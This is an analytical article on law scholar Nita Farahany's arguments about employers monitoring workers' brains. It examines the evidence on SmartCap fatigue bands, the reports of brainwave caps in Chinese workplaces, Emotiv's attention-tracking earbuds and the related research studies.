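# Nita Farahany on employers' monitoring of workers' brains

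## Brain sensors at work and Farahany's concern with them

Brain monitoring at work means recording the electrical activity of employees' brains and using software to estimate how tired, attentive or stressed they are. The usual method is electroencephalography (EEG), which records that activity through sensors on the scalp or in the ear. Hospitals use a cap of 64 or 128 wired electrodes, but manufacturers have reduced this to a few sensors that fit inside a hard hat, a headband or a pair of earbuds. Their customers include mining and trucking companies that want to detect drowsy drivers, and they now also market the devices to firms that want to know how well office staff concentrate.

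Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, has been speaking and writing about employers' monitoring of workers' brains for a decade. She sat on the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues from 2010 to 2017. According to The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*, she also chairs a study committee on mental privacy at the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states. The World Economic Forum's *They're already here* (2016) reports remarks at Davos that outlined her argument about the workplace and touched on SmartCap, an Australian cap that senses fatigue. She made the full argument in 2023, in the book *The Battle for Your Brain*, which has a chapter on work, and in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Neurotech at Work*. In 2026 she commented in LAist's *Would you trust your boss with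 data about your brain?* on California's efforts to regulate brain data, which include AB 1883, a measure restricting employers' use of AI tools that collect such data or infer emotions.

### From electrodes to a score

Farahany is not a neuroscientist, but she has explained the method many times, most fully in a December 2023 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Neurons give off a tiny electrical discharge when they fire. A sensor on the scalp cannot pick out a single cell, but it can detect the characteristic patterns, known as brainwaves, that hundreds of thousands of neurons produce when they fire together. It registers these as a small, constantly changing voltage. Specialists sort brainwaves by speed, from slowest to fastest, into delta, theta, alpha, beta and gamma. Gamma waves run at 30 to 80 cycles a second, according to Macmillan's *The Last Fortress*, the opening chapter of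 Farahany's book. The relative strength of the waves changes with a person's state, and slower waves generally get stronger as someone becomes drowsy.

The electrode also picks up a good deal of voltage that does not come from the brain. The skull weakens the brain's signal before it reaches the surface, while muscles just under the skin produce their own electricity, so a blink, a clenched jaw or a nod registers on the same sensor. Hospital technicians apply gel so that the electrode connects well with the skin. Most wearable devices use dry sensors, and when one slips or lifts slightly, the reading jumps regardless of what the wearer's brain is doing. A clean EEG is therefore especially hard to record from a truck driver who is chewing gum, checking mirrors and bouncing over a rough mine road.

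Software first filters out what it can of the muscle activity and interference, then classifies the remaining signal using patterns found in earlier research. As Farahany describes it, researchers used medical-grade EEG to record people in known states, such as bored, engaged, attentive or daydreaming, and identified the pattern that went with each. They then repeated the exercise with far fewer electrodes to see whether the pattern still showed. A commercial device compares the wearer's signal with patterns of this kind, usually after some calibration to the individual, and reports a score. SmartCap's score is a number from 1 to 5, running from hyper-alert to asleep.

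Farahany says in Judicature's *The Battle for Your Brain* (2024) that some newer algorithms treat blinks and twitches as useful information instead of discarding them. This may well improve fatigue alarms, since tired people blink differently, but it also means that a "brain" score can partly reflect blinking.

A score like this does not reveal what a driver is thinking. The software chooses among a few answers that its developers fixed in advance, so two drivers may both score 2 while one thinks about the road and the other about a divorce. Farahany says that consumer devices cannot decode a person's inner monologue. The research that comes closest has mostly relied on functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen in the brain and requires a scanner the size of a small room. In one such study from 2023, researchers reconstructed passages of stories that people were hearing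 or imagining. Farahany puts its accuracy at over 80%, but the editors of 80,000 Hours add that this figure comes from a measure of similar meaning and that the system did considerably worse on some other measures. Farahany said that nobody had done the same with EEG at the time, though she expected that somebody would. By the time of her Judicature interview, she had dropped her book's caution that none of this was mind reading, but she still rated consumer EEG as weak at decoding words and images.

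Farahany's assessments of how well sensors detect brain states vary. She told 80,000 Hours that the field was "still somewhat of a mess", and that employers might be making serious decisions about people's livelihoods on the basis of noise. In Judicature she called current technology very reliable at detecting brain states and very good at detecting fatigue. These assessments could both be right if sleepiness is much easier to detect than boredom or focus, which is plausible. Even then, each product's accuracy would need to be tested, and a good result for drowsiness would not show that it can detect attention.

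### Signal, inference, viewer, decision

People on all sides of this subject talk about "brain data" as if it were one thing. It helps to keep four things apart.

- **The raw signal** is the record of voltages. Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024), in *Beyond neural data*, compare it to ink, which conveys something only once it forms words on a page. An EEG trace likewise has no meaning until an algorithm processes it.
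- **The inference** is the conclusion that software draws from the signal, such as "tired" or "distracted".
- **The viewer** is whoever gets to see the signal or the inference. It may be the worker alone, a supervisor, the manufacturer, or all of them.
- **The decision** is what somebody does as a result, which could be anything from suggesting a coffee to ending a contract.

According to Wearables Insider (2015), the SmartCap system warned the wearer directly and sent a fatigue rating to a central monitor, where one person could watch a whole fleet of drivers. The brainwave record itself did not go to the monitor, so a supervisor saw only an inference drawn from it. The design does not determine how the rating is used, however. The same rating could prompt a radio call telling the driver to pull over or a note in the driver's file.

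Farahany worries about the raw signal mainly because of what others might do with it later. In the chapter that Macmillan published, she compares sharing it to handing a friend your diary to read one passage, only for the friend to keep a copy of the whole book and consult it whenever they like. A company that stores EEG recordings can analyze them years later with better software and look for things the wearer never agreed to reveal, such as signs of Alzheimer's disease. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview, *When Your Boss Is Tracking Your Brain* (Marcus, 2023), she imagined an employer who hires someone at 23 and, when that person is 43, uses two decades of stored recordings to check how well their brain still works. A file of fatigue scores from 1 to 5 would reveal much less, although even that might show over time who sleeps badly.

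Protecting raw brain signals would not be enough, however, because software can draw similar inferences from other sources. Magee and colleagues list heart rate, eye movements and facial expressions among these sources, and propose the term "cognitive biometrics" for any data that can be used to infer a mental state. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* reports that Farahany and the bioethicist Marcello Ienca fear that laws protecting only direct recordings of nerve activity will not cover the conclusions companies reach by combining those recordings with other data. Outside Farahany's circle, *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare*, a paper on psychiatric care for offenders, similarly separates "neural data" from "mental data" and attributes the threat to freedom of thought to mental data.

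### Cognitive liberty

Farahany wants the law to recognise a right to cognitive liberty, which she defines as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. Scientific American's *New Neurotechnology Is Blurring the Lines around Mental Privacy* traces the phrase to the Center for Cognitive Liberty & Ethics, which dates from 1999. Farahany took it up in 2012, in two law review articles on whether the US Constitution would protect criminal defendants from having their brains searched. She concluded that it probably would not.

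Farahany divides the right to cognitive liberty into three parts. Mental privacy is a person's control over others' access to their brain data and to what can be inferred from it. Freedom of thought protects what someone is actually thinking from interception, manipulation and punishment. Self-determination, the positive part, lets people look at their own brain data and alter their own minds, whether by going to law school or by having a glass of wine. International law already contains all three in some form. Farahany proposed on Duke Law's podcast *The Battle for Your Brain* that the UN Human Rights Committee should recognise cognitive liberty and update the older rights to match.

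Farahany treats freedom of thought as absolute but narrow, and mental privacy as broader but open to balancing against the interests of society. Brain monitoring at work therefore mainly raises questions about mental privacy. An employer who wants to know whether a driver is falling asleep is asking to limit the driver's mental privacy, and the argument is about when such limits are justified.

Farahany argues that brain data should get more protection than the emails and keystroke logs employers already collect in quantity. Her main reason, given on the Duke Law podcast, is that emails, keystrokes and even location records reflect things a person has expressed, by typing the words or driving to the place. A person who feels a flash of irritation at a manager, or whose mind wanders in a meeting, has kept that private and may not have been able to help it. Reason's *Who Owns Your Brain Data?*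 recounts her invented example of a pay negotiation. A company offers an employee a 2 percent raise but would go as high as 10 percent to keep her. She is wearing the company's EEG earbuds, which show that she is pleased with 2 percent, so the negotiation is over before she speaks. The company needs only a crude inference about her mood to gain this advantage, not a reading of her thoughts.

Farahany also argues that people who believe someone is monitoring their brains may start to police their own thoughts. She told CalMatters, in the article that LAist republished, that workers might avoid thinking about matters that could upset an employer, such as organising a union. This could happen even if the sensors were inaccurate, as long as workers believed in them.

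Neither argument shows that brain data is more revealing than the rest of an employer's files today, and Farahany does not claim that it is. In the same article she said that neural data currently reveals less about workers than their keystrokes, social media activity or heart rate, though better hardware and AI may change that. The public seems to rank the data similarly. *U.S. public perceptions of the sensitivity of brain data* (Huang, Paul and colleagues, 2024), which Farahany co-wrote, analysed how 1,450 Americans rated 33 kinds of information on a four-point scale of sensitivity. Respondents sensibly distinguished what someone is thinking from how awake they are. The thoughts in one's mind averaged 3.44, close to the contents of emails at 3.41, while drowsiness and focus, which workplace devices chiefly claim to measure, averaged 2.95 each. The researchers suggest that people may not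 yet know what companies could do with such data, and the survey is old, from December 2017.

The distinction between expressed and unexpressed information is the stronger part of Farahany's case, but it does not apply only to the brain. Software that estimates an employee's mood from their face or pulse also reveals something the employee chose not to express. Farahany, Magee and Ienca accept this in their 2024 paper, which is slightly at odds with the book's picture of the brain as a last fortress.

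### The uses she welcomes

Despite her warnings, Farahany likes much of this technology. She has used an EEG headset to help with migraines, and she looks forward to people tracking their own stress and concentration as they now track their steps. She told Marcus that a device at work might prompt an employee whose mind has begun to wander to take a break. She also approves of short studies in which, say, 30 employees agree to wear sensors for a day or a week to help the company design a less stressful workplace. On the Duke Law podcast, she argued against rushing to ban brain sensors from workplaces.

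Farahany objects to monitoring that employers impose and whose results they control, above all the continuous tracking of attention. She thinks this tracking damages trust and morale and measures the wrong thing, since people often get their best ideas when their minds drift. The imbalance of power matters as much as the sensor, because a worker who needs the job cannot easily refuse to wear the earbuds.

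This mixture of enthusiasm and alarm has confused some people. For a talk at Davos, Farahany commissioned an animation of office brain monitoring as a warning. The clip spread widely online, mostly, she says, because viewers took it for a recommendation. Futurism unfairly read her as welcoming the technology. It also complained that her example of a trucker asleep at the wheel left out the working conditions that exhaust truckers. That complaint has some merit, because a fatigue score can make it easier for a company to schedule punishing shifts right up to the limit of safety.

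Farahany is also inclined to allow fatigue monitoring, even though it fails her test of worker control because a driver does not control a rating that goes to a supervisor. She says she would rather have her tiredness scored than have a camera trained on her face for a whole journey. Her conditions are that the device measures only fatigue and that the employer uses the result for safety, not for hiring or firing. These conditions guard against function creep, the spread of a device or its data to purposes other than the one that justified it. This worried her from the start. In her 2016 World Economic Forum remarks, she listed what else an employer might want to learn from a fatigue cap, including which workers were showing early signs of dementia and so becoming expensive to employ. Seven years later she told Marcus that no existing set of legal rights protected workers from employers who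 scan their brains, so her conditions depended on the employer's restraint.

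## Fatigue monitoring: SmartCap and the reports from China

Fatigue monitoring has a better claim to override a worker's mental privacy than any other use of brain sensors at work. Farahany accepts that society's interests can outweigh that privacy, and a haul-truck driver who falls asleep can kill other people. Asking drivers to stop when they feel tired is not enough, because tired people are bad at judging their own condition. University of Chile researchers explained why in an evaluation of SmartCap, which the manufacturer's chief technology officer circulated as *SmartCap Validation* (Bongers, 2015). A person short of sleep keeps going by making more and more effort, but the brain still occasionally falls asleep for a moment. The person cannot perceive what they missed, so they feel more capable than they are.

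*Smart digital systems for improving workers’ safety and health*, a 2024 case study from the European Union's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, takes nearly the opposite view. It describes workers as the best judges of their own fatigue, with the headband as an aid. It doesn't name the device, but the manufacturer confirms in Wenco's *EU OSHA Case Study* that it is SmartCap. The two views are closer than they look, because a driver may know at the start of a night shift that they slept badly and still not notice a three-second microsleep at four in the morning.

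### From headband to alarm

SmartCap is a 44-gram band that clips inside a hard hat, a baseball cap or a turban. Its fatigue scale dates from work at the University of Queensland in 2004. Wenco International Mining Systems, a subsidiary of Hitachi Construction Machinery, bought the business in 2021, according to SmartCap's listing on the marketplace of Geotab, a vehicle-tracking company. Equipment World's *How SmartCap keeps workers awake* reports that Wenco has since been adding the device to its fleet management software.

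SmartCap Technologies' *Fatigue Levels* explains the company's method in unusual detail. Dry sensors in the band pick up voltage from the forehead. Once a second, a small processor works out how strong each frequency was over the previous five seconds. It takes the slower waves, from 1 to 13 cycles a second, and scales them by the total strength of the faster ones, from 13 to 30. The result is roughly a ratio of drowsiness to wakefulness. The developers found this formula by trying hundreds of combinations and keeping the one that worked best, rather than deriving it from theory.

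A set of neural networks then converts the ratio into a fatigue level. The developers trained them on EEG recordings from many people who had also taken standard tests of sleepiness, so a new wearer does not need to calibrate the band. The scale has five levels, but the driver sees only 2, 3 and 4, plus an intermediate 3+. The software analyses at least 17 seconds of signal before it reports a level, and it must get the same result seven times in a row. If this does not happen within a minute, it shows "fatigue unknown". When it detects possible serious impairment, it shows 3+, then applies stricter checks before moving to 4.

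Level 4 means the risk of a microsleep has risen, not that one has happened. A microsleep can last only a few seconds, so a system that needs 17 seconds of data is better suited to warning of a dangerous state than to detecting each microsleep.

The driver gets the first warning, on a phone or a display in the cab. According to EU-OSHA, if the driver stays at level 4 for two minutes, an alarm goes to the employer, who decides what to do next, such as ordering the driver to pull over. Supervisors can also receive texts and emails, and a dashboard shows them live fatigue levels and the location of each vehicle. The data leave the cab under the band's serial number, not the driver's name, but the employer can match the two.

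Farahany's fear about stored recordings applies less to SmartCap than to other devices. SmartCap Technologies stated that the system discards the EEG as soon as it has calculated a fatigue level, and never stores it or sends it to the display. If Wenco has kept that design, there is no EEG to reanalyse later. The fatigue levels are kept, however, and their uses are expanding, in a mild case of function creep. In slides from April 2026, Wenco (2026) describes using SmartCap to compare "neuro-workload" across jobs and to plan schedules.

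### How often the alarms are wrong

SmartCap Technologies advertised its algorithm as 94.7% accurate at identifying significant impairment from fatigue. The figure comes from a laboratory assessment by the Monash University Accident Research Centre in Australia. Volunteers wore the device while taking the Oxford Sleep Resistance test, which records how often a person fails to respond to a repeated signal. Four misses in a row, or at least 12 seconds without a response, almost certainly meant the person had fallen asleep.

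The Chilean report that Bongers circulated gives the rest of the Monash results. The 94.7% is the test's sensitivity, the share of real sleep episodes that the device detected. Its specificity was 82.1%, which means it raised a false alarm on nearly 18% of the readings where nobody had fallen asleep. Sleep episodes made up only 6.25% of the data, so the Chilean researchers calculated that about 74% of the alarms were potentially false. A lower alarm threshold caught every episode but raised the share of potentially false alarms to 80%.

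The sample may also have been very small. All of these percentages fit a set of 304 readings that included 19 sleep episodes, of which SmartCap caught 18. They also fit multiples of those numbers, but if the set was that small, one more miss would have cut the sensitivity to about 89%.

False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when the event being detected is rare, and drivers on a real shift fall asleep much less often than volunteers in a sleep laboratory. Suppose a mine collects 10,000 one-minute readings from its drivers, and that drivers fell asleep in 100 of them, or 1%. Both numbers are illustrative, but the error rates come from Monash. SmartCap would catch about 95 of the 100 sleep episodes. It would also sound the alarm on about 1,771 of the 9,900 other readings. The mine would get about 1,866 alarms, and about 19 in every 20 would be false.

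No mine would put up with that many false alarms for long, but the product on sale probably does better. The Monash researchers averaged SmartCap's output over a minute, while the commercial version waits for a run of matching results. Some of the "false" alarms may also have been reasonable warnings about people who were close to sleep but managed to stay awake. If these differences raised specificity to 99%, another illustrative number, the mine would get 99 false alarms alongside its 95 real ones, so about half of all alarms would still be false.

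A driver who gets a needless warning loses a few minutes to a coffee break, which is worthwhile if the next warning prevents a crash. The same error does more harm when it reaches a supervisor, and it may affect the same people repeatedly. EU-OSHA reports that between 4% and 7% of a workforce typically account for 75% of risk events, and suggests that some of these workers have undiagnosed sleep disorders. Identifying them is useful if it gets someone treated for sleep apnoea, but some of them might just have brainwaves that the algorithm misclassifies.

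The Chilean evaluation, which a division of the copper company Codelco requested, gives some reason to worry about this. The researchers recorded 15 volunteers for 20 minutes each with both SmartCap and a medical-grade EEG while they watched a screen of 150 crosses and clicked on whichever one turned green. Eight had slept normally and seven had slept for four hours at most. The researchers also analysed SmartCap records from a Codelco mine and from Rio Tinto.

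Across groups, the device's signal resembled the medical EEG, and its fatigue levels rose at night and after lost sleep, as expected. For individuals, the researchers found the results "more equivocal". Brainwave patterns that suggested someone was falling asleep did not always show up in that person's score. Two miners on the night shift had very different proportions of high and low fatigue levels, and the researchers could not tell whether one was more tired or just had a different EEG. In the covering letter, Bongers reported the two favourable findings, about the signal and the daily rhythm, but left out the doubts about individuals, which matter when an employer decides whether to take a driver off a truck.

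Evidence from working mines is thinner. EU-OSHA describes an Australian operation that made the system compulsory on 83 haul trucks in 2012, after which fatigue incidents fell almost to zero, but it mentions no comparison group. Emily Tetzlaff, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Ottawa, ran a multi-year project with the mining company Torex Gold in Mexico. The project found that wearable devices helped haul-truck drivers avoid fatigue-related incidents, according to TimminsToday's *Wearables aiding mine truck drivers in battling on-the-job fatigue*. Tetzlaff later presented *Advancements and Challenges in Fatigue Risk Management in the Mining Industry* (2025) on Wenco's slides, a connection to the manufacturer that is relevant when weighing the result.

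SmartCap staff Bongers and Fisher (2016) acknowledged that a mine running a trial can do very little to assess accuracy formally, and that sites often just ask operators whether the readings matched how they felt. This is a poor check because the device is marketed on the premise that operators misjudge how they feel. In *A method for external validation of fatigue monitoring technologies*, Bongers added that no standard model existed for validating such devices in the field.

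Research on similar devices has not filled the gap. The Australian truck regulator, NHVR (2019), concluded that EEG devices seem to detect driver fatigue, but noted that independent assessment of them had been limited. *Simultaneous detection of physical and mental fatigue using limited-channel EEG* (2026) surveyed the literature and found very few studies of simplified EEG in real jobs, among them one of 14 oil workers, one of 16 construction workers and two of 12 machine operators or crane drivers. Hamann et al. (2026) describe a similar gap in aviation, where most research on mental fatigue still comes from basic laboratory experiments. Hitachi Construction Machinery's *Smart Cap* page advertises 96.7% effectiveness, a figure that is hard for a buyer to interpret without the false alarm rate.

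Employers can also monitor fatigue without monitoring the brain. NRMA's *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025) summarises an Australian research programme that compared several ways of doing this. In a randomised trial with fleet drivers, alarms from Guardian, a camera system that detects closing eyelids, were associated with a 55% fall in fatigue events. A three-minute reaction test, taken on a tablet before driving, was among the best predictors of near-crashes.

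The programme complicates Farahany's view that a fatigue score is less intrusive than a camera pointed at the driver's face. A short test before a shift needs neither EEG nor a camera, but it can't catch tiredness that builds up later. The head of Neumo, which makes an EEG sensor for truck headrests, argues in FleetOwner's *Next-gen fleet safety tech* that cameras detect fatigue only once it shows on the face. He has a product to sell, but his point is reasonable. No trial has yet shown that EEG prevents more crashes than the alternatives.

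### Five thousand companies, and one mine that refused

Farahany often illustrates the spread of brain monitoring by saying that more than 5,000 companies worldwide have adopted SmartCap's technology. She wrote this in Duke Magazine's *The extent of employee surveillance is greater than you know*, and the figure reappeared in April 2023 in Harvard Gazette's *Fighting for our cognitive liberty*, an account of a webinar with her. Neither article gives a source for the figure, and its origin is unclear.

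The figure of 5,000 companies is hard to reconcile with the company's own description of its market. In his paper on validation, Bongers wrote of "moderate adoption" of fatigue monitoring technologies over the previous decade, mostly in mining, and he was describing the whole industry, including the camera systems that compete with SmartCap. Sales may have grown afterwards, particularly in trucking, but 5,000 companies would be a remarkable number of customers for one specialist headband. Someone may have counted users or devices that were later misreported as companies. Without a source, the figure is not good evidence of how common brain monitoring is.

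In *This is the battle for your brain at work*, an excerpt from her book, Farahany writes that unionised workers at Rio Tinto's Hail Creek mine in Queensland refused to wear SmartCaps in 2015 because they feared that management would impose the technology and use it to punish them. She does not say how the dispute ended. The fear is common enough that the industry has a phrase for it, which EU-OSHA records as "get tired and get fired". SmartCap's developers encourage employers to promise in writing that they will not use the system against workers. When Farahany's laboratory asked 110 Americans what concerned them most about others having their brain data, employers came first, well ahead of governments, insurers and hackers.

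The law, as well as solidarity, may have helped the miners at Hail Creek. In a conference talk, *Fatigue Monitoring in Queensland Coal*, Bongers (2019) called the state's coal mines the "glaring exception" to the worldwide acceptance of fatigue monitoring. He blamed legislation that requires the workforce to consent before a mine introduces new criteria for judging whether a coal miner is fit for duty. Farahany tells the Hail Creek story just before arguing that existing laws do little to protect employees from surveillance. That may be true of most places, but in Queensland coal mines, a law that gave workers a collective say and didn't mention brains seems to have held the technology back for years.

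### The reports from China

Nearly everything that English-language commentators say about brain monitoring in Chinese workplaces goes back to one article. At the end of April 2018, the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, published *‘Forget the Facebook leak’* by its Beijing correspondent (Chen 2018). The article described sensors in caps and helmets that sent workers' brainwaves to computers, where software looked for fatigue, lost attention, depression, anxiety or rage. The claims came from several people, most of whom had a reason to promote the technology.

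| Workplace | Who made the claim | What they claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Shanghai high-speed trains | Deayea, the maker of the caps | Drivers wear them regularly, and an alarm sounds if one dozes off |
| Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric, a factory | The company | Managers use the readings to adjust breaks and the pace of work |
| State Grid Zhejiang Electric Power | The official in charge of the programme | Profits have risen by about 2 billion yuan ($315 million) since 2014 |
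| Ningbo Shenyang Logistics | A manager | Trainees make fewer mistakes, and revenue is up 140 million yuan in two years |
| Businesses using Ningbo University's Neuro Cap | Jin Jia, an academic at the university | After a warning, managers ask workers to take the day off or move to a less critical post |

Chen presumably saw some of this. His article opens on a factory floor in Hangzhou with workers in caps, but even there he attributes the description of what the caps do to the company. He quotes no worker or train driver who had worn one. Jin told him that workers at first feared the device could read their minds, but then got used to it. The official at the power company refused to give details of the programme, and the logistics manager did not explain why only trainees wore the sensors. According to the captions, Deayea supplied the photographs of the train driver's cap. Its website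 was the source for the claim that the device was more than 90% accurate.

Outside experts were sceptical within days. MIT Technology Review's *With brain-scanning hats, China signals it has no interest in workers’ privacy* said the technology probably did not work and called the power company's profit claim "incredibly doubtful". The headline of The Verge's *Brain-scanning in Chinese factories probably doesn’t work* also questioned whether the scanning was happening at all. An extract from that article, which Low (2020) reposted, gives muscle activity and sweat as possible causes of false readings. *Ethics in EEG*, from the neuroscience organisation Sapien Labs, summarised the experts' view that nobody had convincingly shown that EEG can predict emotional states or concentration well.

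These doubts apply more to some cases than others. An alarm for a drowsy train driver is plausible, since SmartCap does roughly the same thing, but a cap that detects rage on a production line is not, or at least was not in 2018. Even a device that does not work can do harm, because if a manager believes the reading, a worker who clenched their jaw at the wrong moment still loses a day's work. MIT Technology Review made much the same point when it asked whether companies were reassigning or even dismissing people because of a machine's readings of their emotions.

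Other outlets soon repeated the story in firmer language. Detrick (2018) wrote in *Fortune*'s *Workplace Employee Brainwave Monitoring Is Already a Real Thing* that the newspaper had "found" companies using the technology since 2014, but that date came from an official at the power company. The World Economic Forum's *These Chinese workers' brain waves are being monitored* (2018) also repeated the profit figure. Neither article added independent evidence, so neither confirms the original report.

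Farahany's wording has varied in the same way. In Duke Magazine she stated as fact that thousands of workers in China's government-run corporations regularly have their brains monitored, on production lines, on high-speed trains and in the military. Chen had written that the technology was in use on an "unprecedented scale" and mentioned more than a dozen factories and businesses. But he didn't say how many people wore the sensors, either overall or at the power company, which employed roughly 40,000 people.

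In her interview with Marcus, she was more careful about the factory workers. She said that "there are even reports" of employers tracking their emotions, and that those workers can be sent home. But she still presented the claim about train drivers as an established fact, saying they "are required" to wear the caps. Deayea had claimed only that drivers wore them regularly. Drivers could do that without being required to, and the difference matters in an argument about consent.

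The story was still circulating in 2026, with no newer evidence. LAist repeated that employees at a Chinese electric power company had "reportedly" been sent home or removed from critical posts because of sensors in their hats. That claim is not in Chen's article. Jin mentioned sending people home when describing how managers respond to warnings, and Chen did not connect the remark to the power company or to any particular worker.

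## Tracking attention and productivity

Employers can justify monitoring a haul-truck driver's fatigue as a way to prevent crashes, but usually only productivity can justify tracking an office worker's attention. Even so, Farahany said that many companies were already using technology to track focus, engagement and boredom at work, according to the Harvard Gazette's *We should be fighting for our cognitive liberty, says ethics expert* (2023). Her main example is the MN8, earbuds made by Emotiv, a San Francisco company.

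### How the earbuds score attention

The MN8 has one electrode in each ear and also handles music and calls like ordinary earbuds. Olivier Oullier, then Emotiv's president, presented it to technology executives in Guangzhou in November 2019 and argued that workplaces should adapt to people's brains. Fortune's *These Brain Specialists Have Built Ear Pods to Help You Tune in* (2019) covered the talk and noted an "obvious creepiness factor". The narrator of a promotional video said, "We can detect when you've lost focus."

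As Farahany recounts the talk, Oullier described a data scientist who has spent hours on video calls and is now reviewing code. The software tracks her alpha waves, which cycle roughly ten times a second and tend to be stronger when the mind wanders than when it is attentive. When the software classifies her attention as flagging, a message on her laptop suggests a walk or five minutes of meditation.

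*Are You Ready for Workplace Brain Scanning?*, a 2022 *IEEE Spectrum* article republished by elinfonet, gives an example in which alpha changes in the opposite direction. Alpha and the slower theta waves increase when a worker's attention is high and stress is low, while faster waves increase when attention is low and stress is high. Both accounts could be right, because attention and stress change together in the example and the extra alpha may come from being calm. But in that case, nobody can tell from alpha alone whether a worker is concentrating. Emotiv's product combines alpha with many other measures in a proprietary model.

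The earbuds' two electrodes capture much less than a full headset, so Emotiv's engineers asked volunteers to wear the earbuds and a 14-channel headset at the same time. They used the paired recordings to train software to find signs of attention and stress in the earbuds' weaker signal. This can make the earbuds' results agree with the headset's, but any errors in how the headset measures attention would probably carry over.

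In 2020, Vice's *This Company Wants to Help Your Boss Monitor Your Brainwaves at Work* found no public study of how well the MN8 earbuds measured stress or tiredness. Oullier referred doubters to academic databases. A review had counted 382 studies using Emotiv's 14-electrode Epoc devices, but 277 of those concerned brain-computer interfaces, so they are poor evidence that the two-electrode MN8 works in an office. Robert Desimone, a neuroscientist at MIT who had not tested the MN8, doubted that such a device could produce usable information about attention. Lesley Fellows, a neurology professor at McGill University who had not tested it either, guessed that it would reveal about as much about drowsiness as looking at the person.

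### Who would see the score

Emotiv developed a system called Focus UX with the German software company SAP. Farahany writes that it shares feedback on attention and stress with employees and their managers. If so, a manager could follow one person's concentration through the day and compare it with a colleague's.

SAP's *Adaptive assistance for improved well-being and productivity at work* (2018) instead promised feedback to the user, and software that would adapt the screen to what the user could handle at that moment, "if you want it to". It does not mention managers. Focus UX also came before the earbuds. Nayak (2023), in *Empowering Employees to Optimize their Workday*, dates it to 2018 and says Emotiv developed the MN8 to take its work with SAP further.

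Emotiv's chief executive, Tan Le, told *IEEE Spectrum* that workers using the company's MN8 earbuds would see their own scores and could choose to share a copy anonymously. Employers would receive only team results, such as the hours when a department was most attentive, and nothing for groups too small to be anonymous. Welcome to the Jungle's *How neurotech could boost your performance at work* (2024) reports instead that the earbuds notify managers when a user's concentration dips. If Le's account is right, workers' privacy depends on software settings and contracts, which can change without any change to the earbuds.

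The projects that Emotiv has named were small or exploratory. Emotiv (2018) called Focus UX a "design exploration", and SAP demonstrated it at a conference in Las Vegas. SAP employees later wrote on Emotiv's website about a project on personalised staff training, describing a "vision" and inviting more customers to join. The property company JLL helped clients run short experiments with the MN8, for example to compare remote and office workers. Emotiv and Dell tested breaks timed by brain data. Emotiv's *EEG Headphones for Cognitive Wellness* reports that participants spent 7% more time in an "optimal mental state", which does not necessarily mean they got more work done.

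Emotiv's chief commercial officer, Kim Old, told CalMatters in 2026 that the SAP, Dell and JLL projects were all experiments, LAist reported. There may be other projects, since Emotiv told Vice in 2020 that it had clients in healthcare, transport and several other industries but would not name them. There is much stronger public evidence that companies have tried monitoring workers' brains than that they do it routinely.

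### Programmers and a vibrating scarf

Farahany warns that employers will learn what workers are paying attention to and how closely. She relies on *BrainAtWork* (2017), a study by Hassib, Khamis and colleagues, partly funded by a Bavarian ministry. Eleven students each worked for 90 minutes in a quiet room, using their own laptops and working on their own software projects. A headset with one forehead electrode recorded their EEG, and the researchers encouraged them not to move much. The students labelled their own tasks as central (such as programming), peripheral (such as writing documentation) or "meta" (such as browsing social media or the news).

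Every second, software calculated an engagement score by dividing the strength of the beta waves by the combined strength of the alpha and theta waves. The researchers then trained a separate classifier for each student on this score and two others supplied by the headset's maker. The classifiers recognised between 86% and 99% of the seconds each student spent on central tasks. For meta tasks, the range was 19% to 99%, with a median of 73%. The student at 19% had spent only about 1% of the session on meta tasks, which left few examples for training the classifier.

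These numbers are probably less impressive than they look. Average engagement was 28.7% during central tasks and 28.0% during meta tasks, and some students said social media had engaged them more than boring work. Hassib and colleagues do not explain how they divided the recordings between training and testing. Neighbouring seconds of EEG tend to produce similar scores, so if the researchers used some for training and others for testing, the classifier may have learned to recognise a stretch of the session instead of a type of task.

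An employer would also need each worker to label their own slacking before the software could learto detect it. The researchers' system logged every program and window the students used, and those logs would be an easier way to detect social media browsing, with no need for electrodes.

*AttentivU* (Kosmyna and Maes, 2019), the other study Farahany cites, comes from the MIT Media Lab. It tested an EEG headband paired with a scarf that vibrated when the wearer's engagement, measured by the same ratio of brainwaves, stayed low for 15 seconds. In the main experiment, 36 adults watched video lectures on neural networks, Bitcoin and DNA cloning. The scarf responded to their EEG during one lecture, vibrated at random during another, and stayed still during a third. Another 12 students attended live lectures, four assigned to each kind of feedback. Everyone took a ten-question quiz after each lecture.

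| Scarf | Average EEG engagement, videos (0–100) | Average quiz score, videos | Average quiz score, live lectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responded to EEG | 51.7 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| Vibrated at random | 35.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Did not vibrate | 28.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

The quiz scores are more useful than the engagement scores, because the researchers built the scarf to raise engagement scores. The gaps are large, but some participants could tell the conditions apart. One deliberately ignored a lecture and felt the scarf vibrate, then ignored a later lecture and felt nothing. Kosmyna and Maes called the live-lecture results preliminary. They also excluded three people from the video experiment for moving too much and did not let participants take notes or ask questions, all of which office workers routinely do.

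In a separate test, Kosmyna and Maes (2019) tried AttentivU on 12 adults in a real workplace and reported, again as preliminary results, that it redirected their attention and improved their performance. Users could turn it off when a task did not need focus. This is modest evidence that a private prompt can help a willing worker, but it doesn't show whether a manager can use EEG to compare employees fairly.

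### What employers might do with the scores

Two other researchers also expect function creep. Alexander Kies, a researcher at RWTH Aachen University, told CalMatters that employers would first use monitoring for fatigue and later for management decisions. James Giordano, a neuroethicist at Georgetown University, told *IEEE Spectrum* that companies standardise measurements to make them meaningful, and that these then "very quickly become comparative". Farahany's best precedent is the supermarket chain Tesco, which gave warehouse staff armbands that directed them to items and recorded stock. She writes in *Duke Magazine* that Tesco also tracked unscheduled breaks and used what it learned in decisions about advancement.

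This kind of function creep is plausible, but easier with some devices than others. A fatigue band like SmartCap would need new software and new evidence before it could measure concentration. The MN8 already scores attention and stress, so an employer would only need access to individual results.

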